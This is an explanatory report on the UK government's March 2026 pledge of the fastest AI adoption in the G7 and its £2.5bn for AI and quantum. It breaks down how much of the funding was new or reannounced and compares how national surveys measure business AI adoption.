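# The UK's March 2026 pledge of the fastest AI adoption in the G7, and its £2.5bn for AI and quantum

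## What Reeves announced on 17 March 2026

On 17 March 2026 Rachel Reeves (2026), the UK's Chancellor of the Exchequer, or finance minister, said in *Mais Lecture 2026* that the government was aiming for "the fastest rate of AI adoption of any country in the G7". The government announced £2.5bn for AI and quantum computing the same day. The G7 is a group of seven large, rich economies: the United States, Japan, Germany, the UK, France, Italy and Canada. AI adoption means the use of artificial intelligence by firms, workers or public bodies, though surveys count it in different ways.

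The Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall (2026), had set the same target seven weeks earlier, on 28 January, in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*. She argued that Britain could win the race to adopt AI, but should not try to outbuild the US or China in data centres. Her reason was that the countries that gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies were those that adopted them most widely and deeply, and these were not always the inventors. Reeves made the target part of a plan for the whole economy.

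Reeves left the government on 20 July 2026, according to *Ministerial Appointments* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made John Healey Chancellor, according to *John Healey becomes Chancellor as Andy Burnham names top Cabinet appointments* (Simon Hunt, 2026). Healey's later Budget set different priorities for AI.

### The lecture and its setting

The Mais lecture is a yearly event for the City of London's banking and finance community. According to Bayes Business School's *Mais Lecture Series*, it began in 1978 and is named after Lord Mais, a former Lord Mayor of the City. Chancellors tend to use it to set out their general view of how an economy works, and leave the detail of tax and spending to Budgets. In the best-known example, in 1984, Nigel Lawson argued that policy on interest rates and borrowing should control inflation, while growth and jobs should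 depend on freeing up markets. According to Ethan Croft's *Will Rachel Reeves let history repeat itself?* (2026), eight of the 15 chancellors since 1979 have given the lecture. Reeves is the only person to have given it twice, the first time in March 2024, a few months before the election that brought Labour to power.

Croft also recalled that Rishi Sunak, the last serving chancellor to speak there, had promised "a new culture of enterprise" on the day in 2022 that Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that little came of it. Reeves spoke during a war in Iran, with shipping through the Strait of Hormuz at risk and energy prices under pressure. She said she had not planned to give the speech in such a context and that the conflict would probably push up inflation in the coming months. She argued that the shock confirmed her approach because, like the financial crisis, the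 pandemic and the war in Ukraine, it had exposed how fragile Britain's supply lines were.

Behind the immediate crisis lay an older problem, productivity, which economists usually measure as output per hour worked. It largely determines how fast wages can rise. Bank Underground's *Is UK productivity growth low?* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, gives these yearly growth rates for the market sector, which leaves out most public services:

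| | 1998–2007 | 2008–19 | 2020 to autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| US | 2.9% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| France | 2.4% | 0.7% | −0.3% |
| Germany | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Reeves said that the UK had suffered the sharpest productivity slowdown in the G7 since the financial crisis. The figures for the four G7 countries compared here fit that claim. British productivity growth fell by 2.2 percentage points between the first two periods, compared with 1.7 in France, 1.4 in the US and 1.2 in Germany. Since 2020, Britain has done better than France and Germany but worse than the US.

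Her explanation, that low investment is "the major reason" for the slowdown, is less well supported. It is hard to dispute that investment is low. IPPR's *Rock bottom* (2024), from a centre-left think tank, put total UK investment at the bottom of the G7 in 24 of the previous 30 years, and IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) found that only Canada had lower business investment. It is less clear that low investment is the main cause. Josh Martin's *The UK Productivity Slowdown* (2025) reviewed the research, found little consensus on the causes, and argued that the underlying slowdown began before 2008. In her own first Mais lecture, *Rachel Reeves Mais Lecture 2024*, Reeves cited the economist Jonathan Haskel's finding that the slowdown of the 2010s came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra capital and labour do not explain. If Haskel is right, getting firms to use better technology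 may address the cause more directly than raising investment as such, and the AI part of the 2026 lecture matters more than its place in the argument suggests.

In August 2026 the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, noted that output per hour was still about 5 per cent below the path that official forecasters had expected before Covid. But by its own estimates, which David Milliken reported for Reuters, productivity grew by 1.1 per cent a year over the two years to June 2026, after falling by 0.7 per cent a year in the two years before. Most of that improvement came before the lecture, which complicates any later attempt to credit AI policy with a recovery.

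### Securonomics and the active state

Reeves calls her approach "securonomics", a word she introduced in a May 2023 speech at the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics institute. In that speech, *Securonomics*, she took the Biden administration as a model, citing the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy. According to The Sunday Times' *Rachel Reeves* (2024), the institute's Adam Posen asked afterwards whether this was "zero sum economics", in which one country's gain is another's loss. Reeves has since denied that it is protectionism.

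Reeves (2026) gave the fullest definition of securonomics in a written statement to Parliament on the day of the 2026 lecture. She described it as a strategy for secure and resilient growth, which raises public and private investment through "an active and strategic state". Such a state works with business to expand what the economy can produce, and chooses which industries the country should try to lead and which capabilities it must protect. She contrasted this with the "passive state" of earlier governments, which she said left these matters to markets.

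Emmanuel Igwe, in *What makes Rachel Reeves think she should be picking winners?*, called this old-fashioned dirigisme, or state direction of the economy, under a new name. Reeves had answered that charge in 2024, saying that modern industrial strategy accepts that governments lack information and so works with firms to find out what holds them back. By 2026 ministers' language was somewhat closer to the critics' description. Reeves spoke of "backing strategic national champions". Kendall had compared AI policy to Britain's Olympic funding, which gave most money to the sports most likely to win medals, and had promised to "unashamedly back our winners".

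Reeves's view of AI had also shifted. In the 2024 lecture she listed rapid technological change among three causes of an "age of insecurity", and warned that generative AI could disrupt labour markets and the distribution of income. Two years later she named AI as one of her three greatest opportunities for growth.

### The first choice: regional growth

Reeves called these opportunities her "three big choices", and began with the regions. Britain's large cities outside London lag behind comparable cities in Europe, and she put the gain from bringing northern city regions up to average national productivity at £40bn. Three measures stood out:

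- New City Investment Funds would give £2.3bn in grants, loans and long-term capital over five years to mayors of major city regions, with up to £1.7bn for the north of England.
- Two "growth corridors" would get transport, housing and land. One runs from Oxford to Cambridge, where Reeves doubled an initial £400m for land and infrastructure and cited £2.5bn for the East-West Rail line. The other links Liverpool, Manchester, Bradford, Leeds, Sheffield and York, and has nine million inhabitants.
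- Officials would draw up a plan, for publication at the autumn Budget, to let regional leaders control a share of some national taxes, possibly including income tax. Overall tax rates would not rise.

The last of these could have the largest effect. Britain is unusually centralised, and when a city's economy grows, the extra tax goes mostly to the Treasury, so local leaders have little financial reason to take on unpopular building projects. The new money was also for the regions. According to the written statement, departments would pay for everything Reeves announced that day, including AI, from existing budgets, except for the City Investment Funds and the extra Oxford–Cambridge finance.

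### The second choice: AI and innovation

Reeves described AI as a general-purpose technology that could raise productivity in almost every industry, and as "an invention in the very method of invention", because it speeds up research. She argued that earlier breakthroughs such as the internet and semiconductors came from enterprising governments and businesses working together, and that the same partnership should ensure that working people share in the gains. She drew a four-part strategy from this argument.

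The first item is compute, the processing power, mostly in data centres, that AI needs. Reeves wanted enough of it in the UK to protect sensitive data, withstand global shocks and support domestic users. She did not aim for self-sufficiency, and said that data centres were "not an end in themselves".

The second part was to compete where Britain is already strong, which Reeves said included AI applications, chip design and cyber security. She accepted that the country could not own the whole "stack", the layers of technology that run from chips up to finished products. She wanted it to hold a "sovereign edge" in chosen areas rather than build a "sovereign wall". This part had the most policy, including £500m for British AI companies, a promise to buy up to £1bn of quantum computers, limits on clauses that stop staff from joining rival firms, and "Growth Labs" in which ministers could temporarily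 relax rules to test new products.

Reeves turned to adoption third, and included the G7 target here. She devoted only a few sentences to it, mentioning funding for adoption in AI Growth Zones (areas the government has chosen for data centres), the use of AI in hospitals, schools and social care, and a summit to bring technology firms together with companies ready to use their products.

She said the fourth part, equipping workers, was the most important. The government hoped to train up to ten million people in AI skills, and a new AI Economics Institute would track the effects on productivity and jobs.

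The four parts sometimes conflict. A firm that wants to adopt AI quickly will often buy an American product, which does nothing for British suppliers and may increase the dependence that the first part is meant to limit. Reeves did not say which aim should take priority.

Reeves connected the parts of her announcement by arguing that Britain had three options. It could "bury our heads in the sand" and let other countries shape and own AI. It could leave AI to the market, in which case "a super-wealthy few" would decide who gains and who bears the risk. Or it could "chart our own path", with an active state protecting British interests. Described this way, the third option is the only one anybody would pick, partly because it is broad enough to include almost any policy in which the government does something. The first two also overlap, because the largest AI companies are American and leaving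 AI to the market would in practice leave much of it to another country.

At least two other options were open, and both came up within weeks. One is to build capability jointly with other countries. In April, Kendall (2026) proposed in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that Britain invest with fellow "middle powers" in parts of the AI supply chain where they share an advantage, and pointed to a group of 13 countries that already cooperates on quantum technology. Joint investment can fit within Reeves's third option, but it makes that option's name, "our own path", misleading.

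Kendall acknowledged calls in Parliament to pause AI but rejected them as "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, because other nations would go on developing the technology to Britain's disadvantage. That is a serious objection to a pause by Britain alone, but a much weaker one to limits that many countries adopt together. The government has not dismissed joint rules in general. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported in December that ministers would seek common AI safeguards through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a larger group of major economies, before introducing an AI law at home.

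### The third choice: closer ties with the EU

Reeves's last choice was a deeper relationship with the European Union, which Britain left in 2020. She said that leaving might have cost as much as 8 per cent of GDP; in 2024 she had cited an official estimate of 4 per cent in the long run. The government still ruled out rejoining the EU's single market or customs union, as Khaleej Times' *Reeves says Britain to align more with EU rules* (2026) noted. Short of that, Britain would adopt EU rules in further areas where doing so passed three tests:

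1. It should bring higher growth and investment, more jobs and lasting benefits to consumers.
2. The future direction of EU policy in the area should be stable enough, and close enough to British aims.
3. It should preserve or improve Britain's economic and national security.

Keeping separate rules would be "the exception, not the norm", reserved for sectors with unique characteristics or strategic importance. Reeves did not say whether AI was such a sector. It would seem to qualify, since she had just called it the defining technology of the era and a matter of sovereignty. It might also have failed the second test that spring. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law with strict duties for "high-risk" systems, was under revision. Simon Chandler (2026) reported on 1 May, in *UK Tech Ministers Opposing Government Plans to Align with EU AI Rules*, that EU governments and the European Parliament had not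 agreed on the changes.

Chandler's main subject was a dispute inside the British government. Technology ministers had told the Financial Times they feared that alignment would bring in the EU's AI rules, and one unnamed source credited Britain's "more laissez-faire approach" with attracting investment. The lecture, however, had described leaving AI to the market as one of two wrong answers. In the Commons on 20 May, an opposition MP asked the technology minister Kanishka Narayan to rule out binding the industry to EU law. Narayan praised British "sovereign strength" but neither ruled out nor confirmed such a move, according to *EU Regulatory Alignment* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

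### The speech and the press release

Much of what people remember from 17 March appears in a press release the government issued hours before Reeves spoke, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, rather than in her lecture. The release's opening line has the Chancellor saying that the UK "will see the fastest adoption of AI in the G7". In the published lecture she said "we want", which commits her to less. The release also listed innovation and AI first among the three opportunities, where the lecture began with the regions, and it quoted Reeves as expected to announce "an ambitious plan" for the fastest adoption. That phrase does not appear in the published text, which omits some party-political passages. The text also contains no separate adoption plan, and covers adoption as the third part of a wider strategy.

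The release leaves out the AI Economics Institute, the adoption summit and the four-part strategy, all of which are in the lecture. Only the release gives the largest numbers: the £2.5bn total for AI and quantum, and the forecast that quantum computing could bring more than 100,000 jobs and £212bn of economic impact over two decades. The £2.5bn Reeves mentioned in the lecture was for the railway between Oxford and Cambridge.

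## What the £2.5bn pays for

The £2.5bn consists of £500m for the Sovereign AI Fund, which supports British AI companies, and £2bn for quantum technologies, which use the behaviour of atoms and smaller particles to compute, measure and communicate. In *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, the Treasury listed up to £1bn to buy quantum computers, £205m for sensing, £125m for networking, £13.8m for research hubs and £12m for a skills centre. Those items total about £1.36bn, leaving some £640m of the quantum money unitemised.

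### The other £640m

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then responsible for AI policy, published a fuller list the same day in *UK's "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*. It split the £2bn into £1bn for buying computers and "over £1 billion over the next 4 years" for developing the technology, training people and building facilities. The second sum includes over £500m for quantum computing, £90m for infrastructure and £20m for skills and commercialisation. The quantum computing and infrastructure money makes up most of the gap, and the "over" in DSIT's figures can account for the rest.

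The lines under the four-year heading in DSIT's list come to about £1.35bn, which is too much for "over £1 billion", so some must include others. The line of "over £400 million" for sensing and navigation, together with skills and infrastructure, is probably a subtotal, because the separate lines for sensing, networking, infrastructure and skills come to £440m.

The small items are also part of the £2bn, although the Treasury implied otherwise by calling the £13.8m "extra" and the £12m "further". DSIT listed the £13.8m under its four-year heading. In *UK leads the world into the quantum age*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research, described both sums as its own investments within the £2bn package. The £12m skills centre probably makes up most of DSIT's £20m for skills and commercialisation.

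### New money, reannounced money and ceilings

New money is funding that the government is adding to its spending plans and has not promised before. Reannounced money is funding from a published plan or budget that a minister presents again, perhaps with more detail. An "up to" figure is a maximum, so the government could spend much less and still keep its promise.

By these definitions, about £1.5bn of the £2.5bn was reannounced and the other £1bn was a ceiling. No line was clearly new money. The yearly averages below assume even spending over the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030.

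| Line | Amount | When | Average a year | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £125m | Reannounced |
| Buying quantum computers | up to £1bn | after 2030 | none set | "Up to" ceiling |
| Quantum computing, other support | over £500m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | over £125m | Reannounced |
| Quantum sensing and navigation | £205m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £51m | Reannounced |
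| Quantum networking | £125m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £31m | Reannounced |
| Quantum infrastructure | £90m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £23m | Reannounced |
| Quantum skills and commercialisation, probably including the £12m centre | £20m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £5m | Reannounced |
| Quantum research hubs | £13.8m | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £3m | Reannounced |

Some of the smaller allocations may have been new. The research hubs, for instance, may not have known in February that they would get another £13.8m. But UKRI was dividing up a total it had already published, so the hubs' extra money did not add to public spending.

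The AI money goes back to the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. It gave DSIT £2bn to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's AI strategy. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that this included up to £500m for a new Sovereign AI Unit. The £500m appeared later that month in the government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*, part of its Industrial Strategy.

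Ministers then kept announcing the money. In September 2025 the technology minister, Narayan (2025), wrote in *Sovereign AI Unit* that "up to £500million" would be available from April 2026. On 20 November the UK government's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* put the sum at "almost £500 million" and named the venture capitalist James Wise as the unit's chair. Tech.eu's *UK government announces billions of pounds of AI investment* was by then calling the unit "previously announced". In January 2026 a one-year progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* again gave the figure as "up to £500 million". By the time of the lecture, the sum, purpose and starting month had been public for at least six months. In June 2026 Narayan (2026) said in *Sovereign AI Fund* that the "around £500 million" covered research funding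 and access to public computing power as well as buying shares in companies.

The four-year quantum money has a similar history. UKRI set it out in December 2025, in *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, as £1,013m for quantum technologies. The yearly amounts rise from £169m in 2026–27 to £249m, £297m and £298m, so the flat averages in the table overstate the early years. Three weeks before the lecture, the science minister Lord Vallance told the House of Lords that the government would invest £1bn in quantum over four years, as much as in the previous decade (Hansard, 2026). Schomberg (2026) reported for Reuters, in *UK's Reeves to pledge 1 billion pounds for quantum procurement*, that the Treasury acknowledged £1bn of the £2bn had been previously announced. WiredGov's *UK Government announces up to £2 billion for quantum technologies* (2026) identified that £1bn as the money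 in UKRI's December budgets.

Part of that £1bn was announced even earlier. The Industrial Strategy had promised £670m for quantum computing, and in June 2025 City AM's *UK backs quantum with £500m* reported "over £500m" for quantum computing and related technologies. The £670m cannot simply be added to UKRI's budget or compared directly with DSIT's "over £500 million" for computing. Narayan (2025) explained in *Quantum Technology* that it includes ten years of funding for the National Quantum Computing Centre, a public laboratory. Some of it will therefore arrive after 2030, which probably explains why DSIT's four-year figure is lower.

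The plan to buy quantum computers was the only large item that was new on 17 March. The UK government's *Contracts for Innovation*, which sets out the terms of the competition that starts the process, puts the purchase "beyond 2030". But HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set budgets only until 2028–29 for day-to-day spending and 2029–30 for capital, which means long-lasting assets such as computers. Reeves had said that existing budgets would cover the AI and quantum measures, but no budget exists yet for the years in which the government would buy these machines. Whoever is in office after the next election, due by August 2029, will have to find the money or drop the plan.

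The development contracts come before any purchase and are much smaller. The government expected to award up to ten in the first round, each worth at most £14m, for a maximum of £140m between October 2026 and September 2028. Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that runs the competition, kept the right to revoke even this funding without notice if the government withdrew its commitment.

A ceiling can still be useful. The Treasury argued that the prospect of a government order would help quantum companies prove demand for their products and raise private capital. That could happen well before the state pays for a machine, if investors believe the order will come.

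The total is also less firm than it appeared in the headlines. In a written statement that day, Kendall (2026) told Parliament that the quantum investment was "up to £2 billion", and ministers had usually described the AI money as "up to" or "almost" £500m. In its release, the Treasury kept "up to" for the purchase of computers but dropped it from the £500m, £2bn and £2.5bn figures.

Without the purchase, the package comes to about £378m a year until March 2030, with £125m for the Sovereign AI Fund and £253m for quantum. Over those four years, that is roughly 2.6 per cent of DSIT's £58.5bn budget. A yearly figure for the whole £2.5bn would mean little, because the government has not said when after 2030 it would spend the last £1bn. NSSIF, a government fund that invests in national security technology, said the £2bn for quantum would run "over the next decade", which would average £200m a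 year.

### Was it a record?

The Treasury called both the £2.5bn and the £2bn for quantum "record", without saying what record they broke. The £2bn was not a record headline figure for quantum. In 2023 the previous, Conservative government promised £2.5bn for quantum research and development over the ten years from 2024, according to techUK's *UK Quantum Strategy published*. That equals the 2026 pledge for quantum and AI together. The 2023 plan averaged £250m a year. UKRI's current quantum budget averages £253m a year, which is slightly less after inflation.

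UKRI's December budgets had already given the two technologies more than the £2.5bn announced in March, with £1,584m for AI and £1,013m for quantum, nearly £2.6bn in all. For AI alone, the March announcement was about half the size of the November 2025 one. The November package included the same money for the Sovereign AI Unit, up to £250m for computing power, up to £137m for the use of AI in science and up to £100m to buy AI hardware from British start-ups. These items total nearly £1bn, though some of that was not new either.

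Actual spending gives more support to the word "record". The national quantum programme invested just over £1.1bn between 2014 and mid-2025, or about £100m a year, and the planned rate is two and a half times that. UKRI cautioned that its latest budgets are a guide to spending and may change, and that they are not directly comparable with earlier ones because it has reorganised its categories. Still, accounting changes are unlikely to explain so large a gap. British public spending on quantum is probably heading for a record, but UKRI's budgets had put it on that path three months before the lecture.

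### How much of it goes on adopting AI

Reeves's target was for AI adoption, but almost none of the £2.5bn pays firms, hospitals or councils to start using AI. The quantum money supports a different technology, which an accountancy firm doesn't need in order to use AI for its paperwork. When officials talk about "adoption" in quantum, as Narayan did in describing the National Quantum Computing Centre's work, they mean the adoption of quantum computers. Vallance told the Lords that AI and quantum "will come together" and be extremely powerful in combination, but also said in the same debate that quantum computers will be best for quantum problems, such as drug discovery.

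The Sovereign AI Fund pays companies that make AI. When an MP asked in May 2026 how ministers would judge the fund, Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*, said they would look at how well it grew important AI companies and kept them in the UK, attracted private capital and strengthened the wider AI sector. A year earlier, techUK's *Industrial Strategy 2025* had reported similar measures: investment raised, start-ups supported, partnerships and research rankings. The fund could do well on all these measures even if the share of British firms using AI did not change.

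The government does pay for AI adoption, but under other headings. The 2025 sector plan listed an AI Adoption Fund separately from the Sovereign AI Unit. In November 2025 ministers promised each AI Growth Zone £5m for business adoption and local skills, or £25m across the five zones the government had designated by January 2026. By June 2026 ministers had committed over £200m to AI adoption, according to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), a progress report on the first year. Together these two sums equal about 9 per cent of the £2.5bn, but the Treasury did not list either as part of it.

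Ministers' argument for spending on supply appears in the foreword to the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan*, where Kendall described a choice between remaining "dependent on technologies developed and controlled elsewhere" and building British capability. Applied to adoption, the argument would be that organisations commit more readily to a technology that no foreign company or state can withdraw, and that domestic suppliers can fit their products to British customers and rules.

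For some buyers this is plausible. Martin Bellamy, who runs the data-centre company AI Pathfinder, welcomed the November package, saying that public bodies, industry and the security services demand secure infrastructure that keeps sensitive data in Britain. His company sells such infrastructure, but a defence agency would understandably hesitate to send its files abroad.

The same worry seems less likely to hold back most businesses, which already run on foreign software. The government's evidence on the benefits of adoption does not depend on where the technology comes from. According to the 2025 sector plan, British firms that adopt technology have 19 per cent higher turnover per worker, after allowing for other differences between firms. In January, Kendall argued for the adoption target on the grounds that wide use of a technology matters more than inventing it. If so, a pound spent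 helping a manufacturer use an American model well might do more for the G7 target than a pound invested in a British competitor to that model.

Ministers' figures for the returns on research funding measure economic benefit and company growth, not AI adoption. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kendall (2025) put the long-run net benefit of civil public research at £8 for every £1 spent. Kendall also wrote that firms that won their first research grant increased turnover by 23 per cent and employment by 21 per cent over six years, compared with similar firms that got no support. That is a good reason to think that public money can help technology companies grow, but it is not evidence that their customers take up AI any sooner.

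The sector plan put the AI sector's gross value added, the value of what it produces, at £5.8bn in 2023, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the British economy. If the fund helped to double that, the companies would do very well, but national output would barely rise unless businesses in the rest of the economy also used their products.

The fund made its first equity investment in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company whose customers are more likely to be other technology firms than shops or factories. By June 2026 it had made three such investments. Even if supply encourages adoption in the long run, companies at this stage are unlikely to affect how many British businesses use AI in the next year or two.

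## What "the fastest AI adoption in the G7" means and how to measure it

Britain has pledged to adopt AI faster than the other six G7 countries, but the government appears never to have said how to measure this. From January to July 2026, ministers repeated the target in speeches, policy papers and parliamentary answers without giving a measure of adoption, a starting figure or a deadline. They were more specific about training. In June, the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) promised to train 10 million workers by 2030 and reported that workers had taken more than 1.7 million courses by April.

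### What ministers promised

Ministers have described the target in two different ways. The leading adopter has the highest level of use, while the fastest adopter has the quickest rise in use and may still be well behind. In a January press release, the UK government promised to make Britain both "the leading AI adopter in the G7" and "the fastest adopting AI country". In March Reeves spoke of the "fastest rate". Baroness Lloyd, a government spokesperson in the House of Lords, used the same phrase in an April written answer that justified the ambition by AI's possible effect on productivity (Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). On 5 June the technology minister told an MP that the UK would be "the leading adopter" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later Kendall returned to "the fastest AI adopter".

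The closest thing to an official baseline is one sentence in the June paper. It puts business adoption in Britain on a par with "European peers, such as Germany, Netherlands, Belgium", and ranks the country in the top 10 to 15 worldwide for use by individuals. It gives no percentages, and Germany is the only other G7 member it names.

At a Business and Trade Committee hearing on 8 July, published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), MPs came close to asking what the target was for. The chair, Liam Byrne, asked whether ministers wanted AI to create a booming technology industry, to keep the Industrial Strategy's eight sectors at the cutting edge, or to help the long tail of firms with poor productivity. He warned that doing all three would be "a hell of an ask". The business minister Blair McDougall pointed to sector plans that the government had yet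 to publish, and half accepted Byrne's summary that ministers were still figuring it out. Each aim would need its own measure. Wide use of AI among ordinary firms, for example, would be evidence of progress on the third aim, but little evidence that British banks were ahead of American ones.

At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, all the G7 leaders committed to helping small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, according to *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, a paper from Canada's industry ministry (ISED). Because the British target is a ranking, the UK could double its use of AI and still miss the target, or meet it with little progress if the other six countries made less.

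### The highest level or the quickest rise

Suppose that in one year the share of firms using AI rises from 20 to 30 per cent in country A and from 40 to 52 per cent in country B.

| | Start | End | Rise in percentage points | Proportional growth | Users per 100 non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 30% | 10 | 50% | 25 to 43 (up 71%) |
| Country B | 40% | 52% | 12 | 30% | 67 to 108 (up 63%) |

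B has the higher level and gained more points, but A grew faster in proportion, so either government could accurately say it had the fastest adoption.

Growth in percentage points and proportional growth favour countries at different stages of adoption. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. In the simplest model, the logistic curve, the yearly rise in points is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share already using the technology. This rise is largest when *p* is one half, so measuring in points favours countries near the middle of the curve. Proportional growth depends only on 1 − *p*, so it is highest at the start and then falls, which favours latecomers.

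The last column of the table avoids this problem. In the logistic model, the number of users per non-user grows at a constant rate while a country keeps up the same underlying pace, whatever stage it has reached. By that standard, A is a little faster than B. Statisticians would probably regard this as the fairest reading of "fastest rate", but a chancellor seems unlikely to use it in a speech.

Reeves also did not say whether Britain should have the fastest rise in one year, over a parliament or at some point before an unnamed date. Some G7 countries have a new survey every few weeks, so a government that could choose the period afterwards would often find a favourable one.

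### Whose use counts, and how much of it

Reeves also did not say whose adoption would count, and the choice makes a large difference. In British figures that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published together in July 2026, about 35 per cent of businesses with ten or more staff reported using at least one AI technology, while 55 per cent of people in work reported using AI for work or education. Some of the gap arises because the second figure includes study and the self-employed. Employees also use AI tools on their own initiative, and a manager filling in a form for the whole company may not know about this or may not regard it as the company's use.

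The usual measure of adoption, the share of organisations using AI, is no longer informative for government departments. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reported that all 30 departments in a survey used AI, up from 81 per cent a year earlier. That share cannot rise any further, however little AI each department uses. Only 30 per cent had issued a general instruction to staff to use it, up from 10 per cent.

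The gap between using AI at all and building it into the work is even wider. Among businesses with ten or more staff that use AI, only 10 per cent told the ONS they use it "extensively", which is about 3.5 per cent of all businesses of that size. Since late 2023, the share of businesses using any AI has nearly tripled, but the average number of AI technologies in each business that uses AI has risen only from about 1.4 to 1.6.

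Measuring how extensively firms use AI can also reverse a ranking. Among British businesses, 49 per cent of those with 250 or more staff use AI, against 28 per cent of those with fewer than ten. But of the businesses that use it, only 9 per cent of the largest do so extensively, against 17 per cent of the smallest. Multiplying these figures gives similar shares of extensive users among all firms of each size, at 4.4 per cent of the largest and 4.8 per cent of the smallest. The ONS had only just added the question about extent of use and treats the answers as early indications, partly because large firms were often unsure.

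Surveys of small firms give very different figures for AI use. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* described a survey of 1,320 micro and small businesses, in which 21 per cent used AI regularly and 6 per cent had embedded it in daily work across the business. The insurer Simply Business put use among small businesses at 47 per cent. These surveys need not contradict each other, since a café owner who once asked a chatbot for a menu counts as a user in the second but not as a regular user in the first.

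In its June paper, the government said the real gains would come from "deep adoption", which it defined as redesigning how a business works instead of only speeding up existing tasks. A factory whose AI adjusts maintenance and energy use in real time would qualify, but an office that drafts emails with a chatbot would not. McDougall told the committee in July that adoption was "often quite widespread but quite shallow". By November this had become a common view in business. An essay collection from the British Chambers of Commerce included titles such as "Depth over speed" and "Britain has adopted AI. Now it needs to go deeper".

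In the month of the lecture, Kieran Fernandes, who runs Durham University's business school, argued in *Can the UK achieve the fastest AI adoption in the G7* (Fernandes, 2026) that Britain could meet the ambition only if it treated adoption as something that has to spread across businesses, regions and public services, and not as a matter of investing in technology. Spreading adoption that widely is a sensible policy aim, but it makes the target harder to judge, because the simplest available statistic, the share of firms using any AI, can rise quickly while most of the economy changes little.

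### How the main surveys count

The government's own measure is its AI adoption survey. DSIT commissioned the first wave in early 2025, and Technopolis, which helped carry it out, reported that 16 per cent of 3,500 businesses used at least one AI technology. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the second wave, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, on 29 October 2026. Interviewers telephoned a representative sample of UK businesses between 7 January and 21 April and completed 3,503 interviews, which they followed with 50 longer conversations and case studies.

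Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that the share of businesses using AI had doubled to 32 per cent, and was 52 per cent among larger firms. Information and communication had the highest share of the ten industry groups, at 61 per cent, followed by real estate at 45 per cent. Most users relied on simple tools, especially for generating text.

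| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | 16% | 32% |
| Plans to introduce it | 5% | 6% |
| No current plans | 29% | 24% |
| AI not relevant to the business | 51% | 38% |

A rise of 16 points is far too large to be chance. With about 3,500 interviews, the margin of error on a figure like 32 per cent is roughly 1.5 points either way, or somewhat more after the answers are weighted to match the business population. But the rise may not all be new use of AI, because the survey relies on what business people report and so also reflects whether they recognise AI when they use it. The largest fall was among firms that had thought AI irrelevant to them, and some of these may already have been using it inside office or accounting software without calling it AI.

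ONS surveys far more businesses, and does so more often. Its voluntary fortnightly business survey received 38,637 responses in the second half of June 2026, a response rate of 26.7 per cent. The survey leaves out agriculture, energy supply, public services, and finance and insurance. The last is a surprising omission, because finance and insurance is among the heaviest users of AI in other countries' surveys. ONS shows businesses a list of technologies and counts those that tick at least one as AI users. Its headline figure covers only businesses with ten or more staff, because each very small firm in the sample represents so many others that a few unusual answers could move the total.

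The US Census Bureau asks employers outside farming whether they used AI in the last two weeks. The share that had stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Because the window is short, a firm that uses AI only for its annual report would usually answer no.

The American series also shows how much a change of wording can affect the measured rate. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about AI in "any of its business functions", as the Federal Reserve (2026) noted, which also covers uses such as marketing and bookkeeping. The rate rose from about 9 per cent in the middle of 2025 to about 18 per cent by the end of the year, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Allen also calculated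 that adoption had grown by 68 per cent in the year to September, before the change. At that pace, the old question would have produced about 12 per cent in December. Most of the remaining six points probably came from the new wording, though faster adoption may have contributed.

Canada still uses the narrower definition, asking whether a business used AI in producing goods or delivering services, but its question covers the previous 12 months. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) gives a rate of 19.2 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, almost the same as the American rate. The similarity means little, because the Canadian question counts fewer uses of AI over a much longer period.

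The standard source for Germany, France and Italy is Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Its yearly survey covers firms with ten or more staff and, like the ONS survey, counts those that use at least one technology from a list. The UK has left the Eurostat survey, so British officials compare Eurostat's figures with those from ONS. These figures are more comparable than any for the UK and North America, though the lists and dates differ. Japan's main official survey of business technology covers companies with 100 or more employees, and large companies everywhere use more AI than small ones. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, collects national results in one database and aligns them where it can, but it cannot remove differences in what each country asked.

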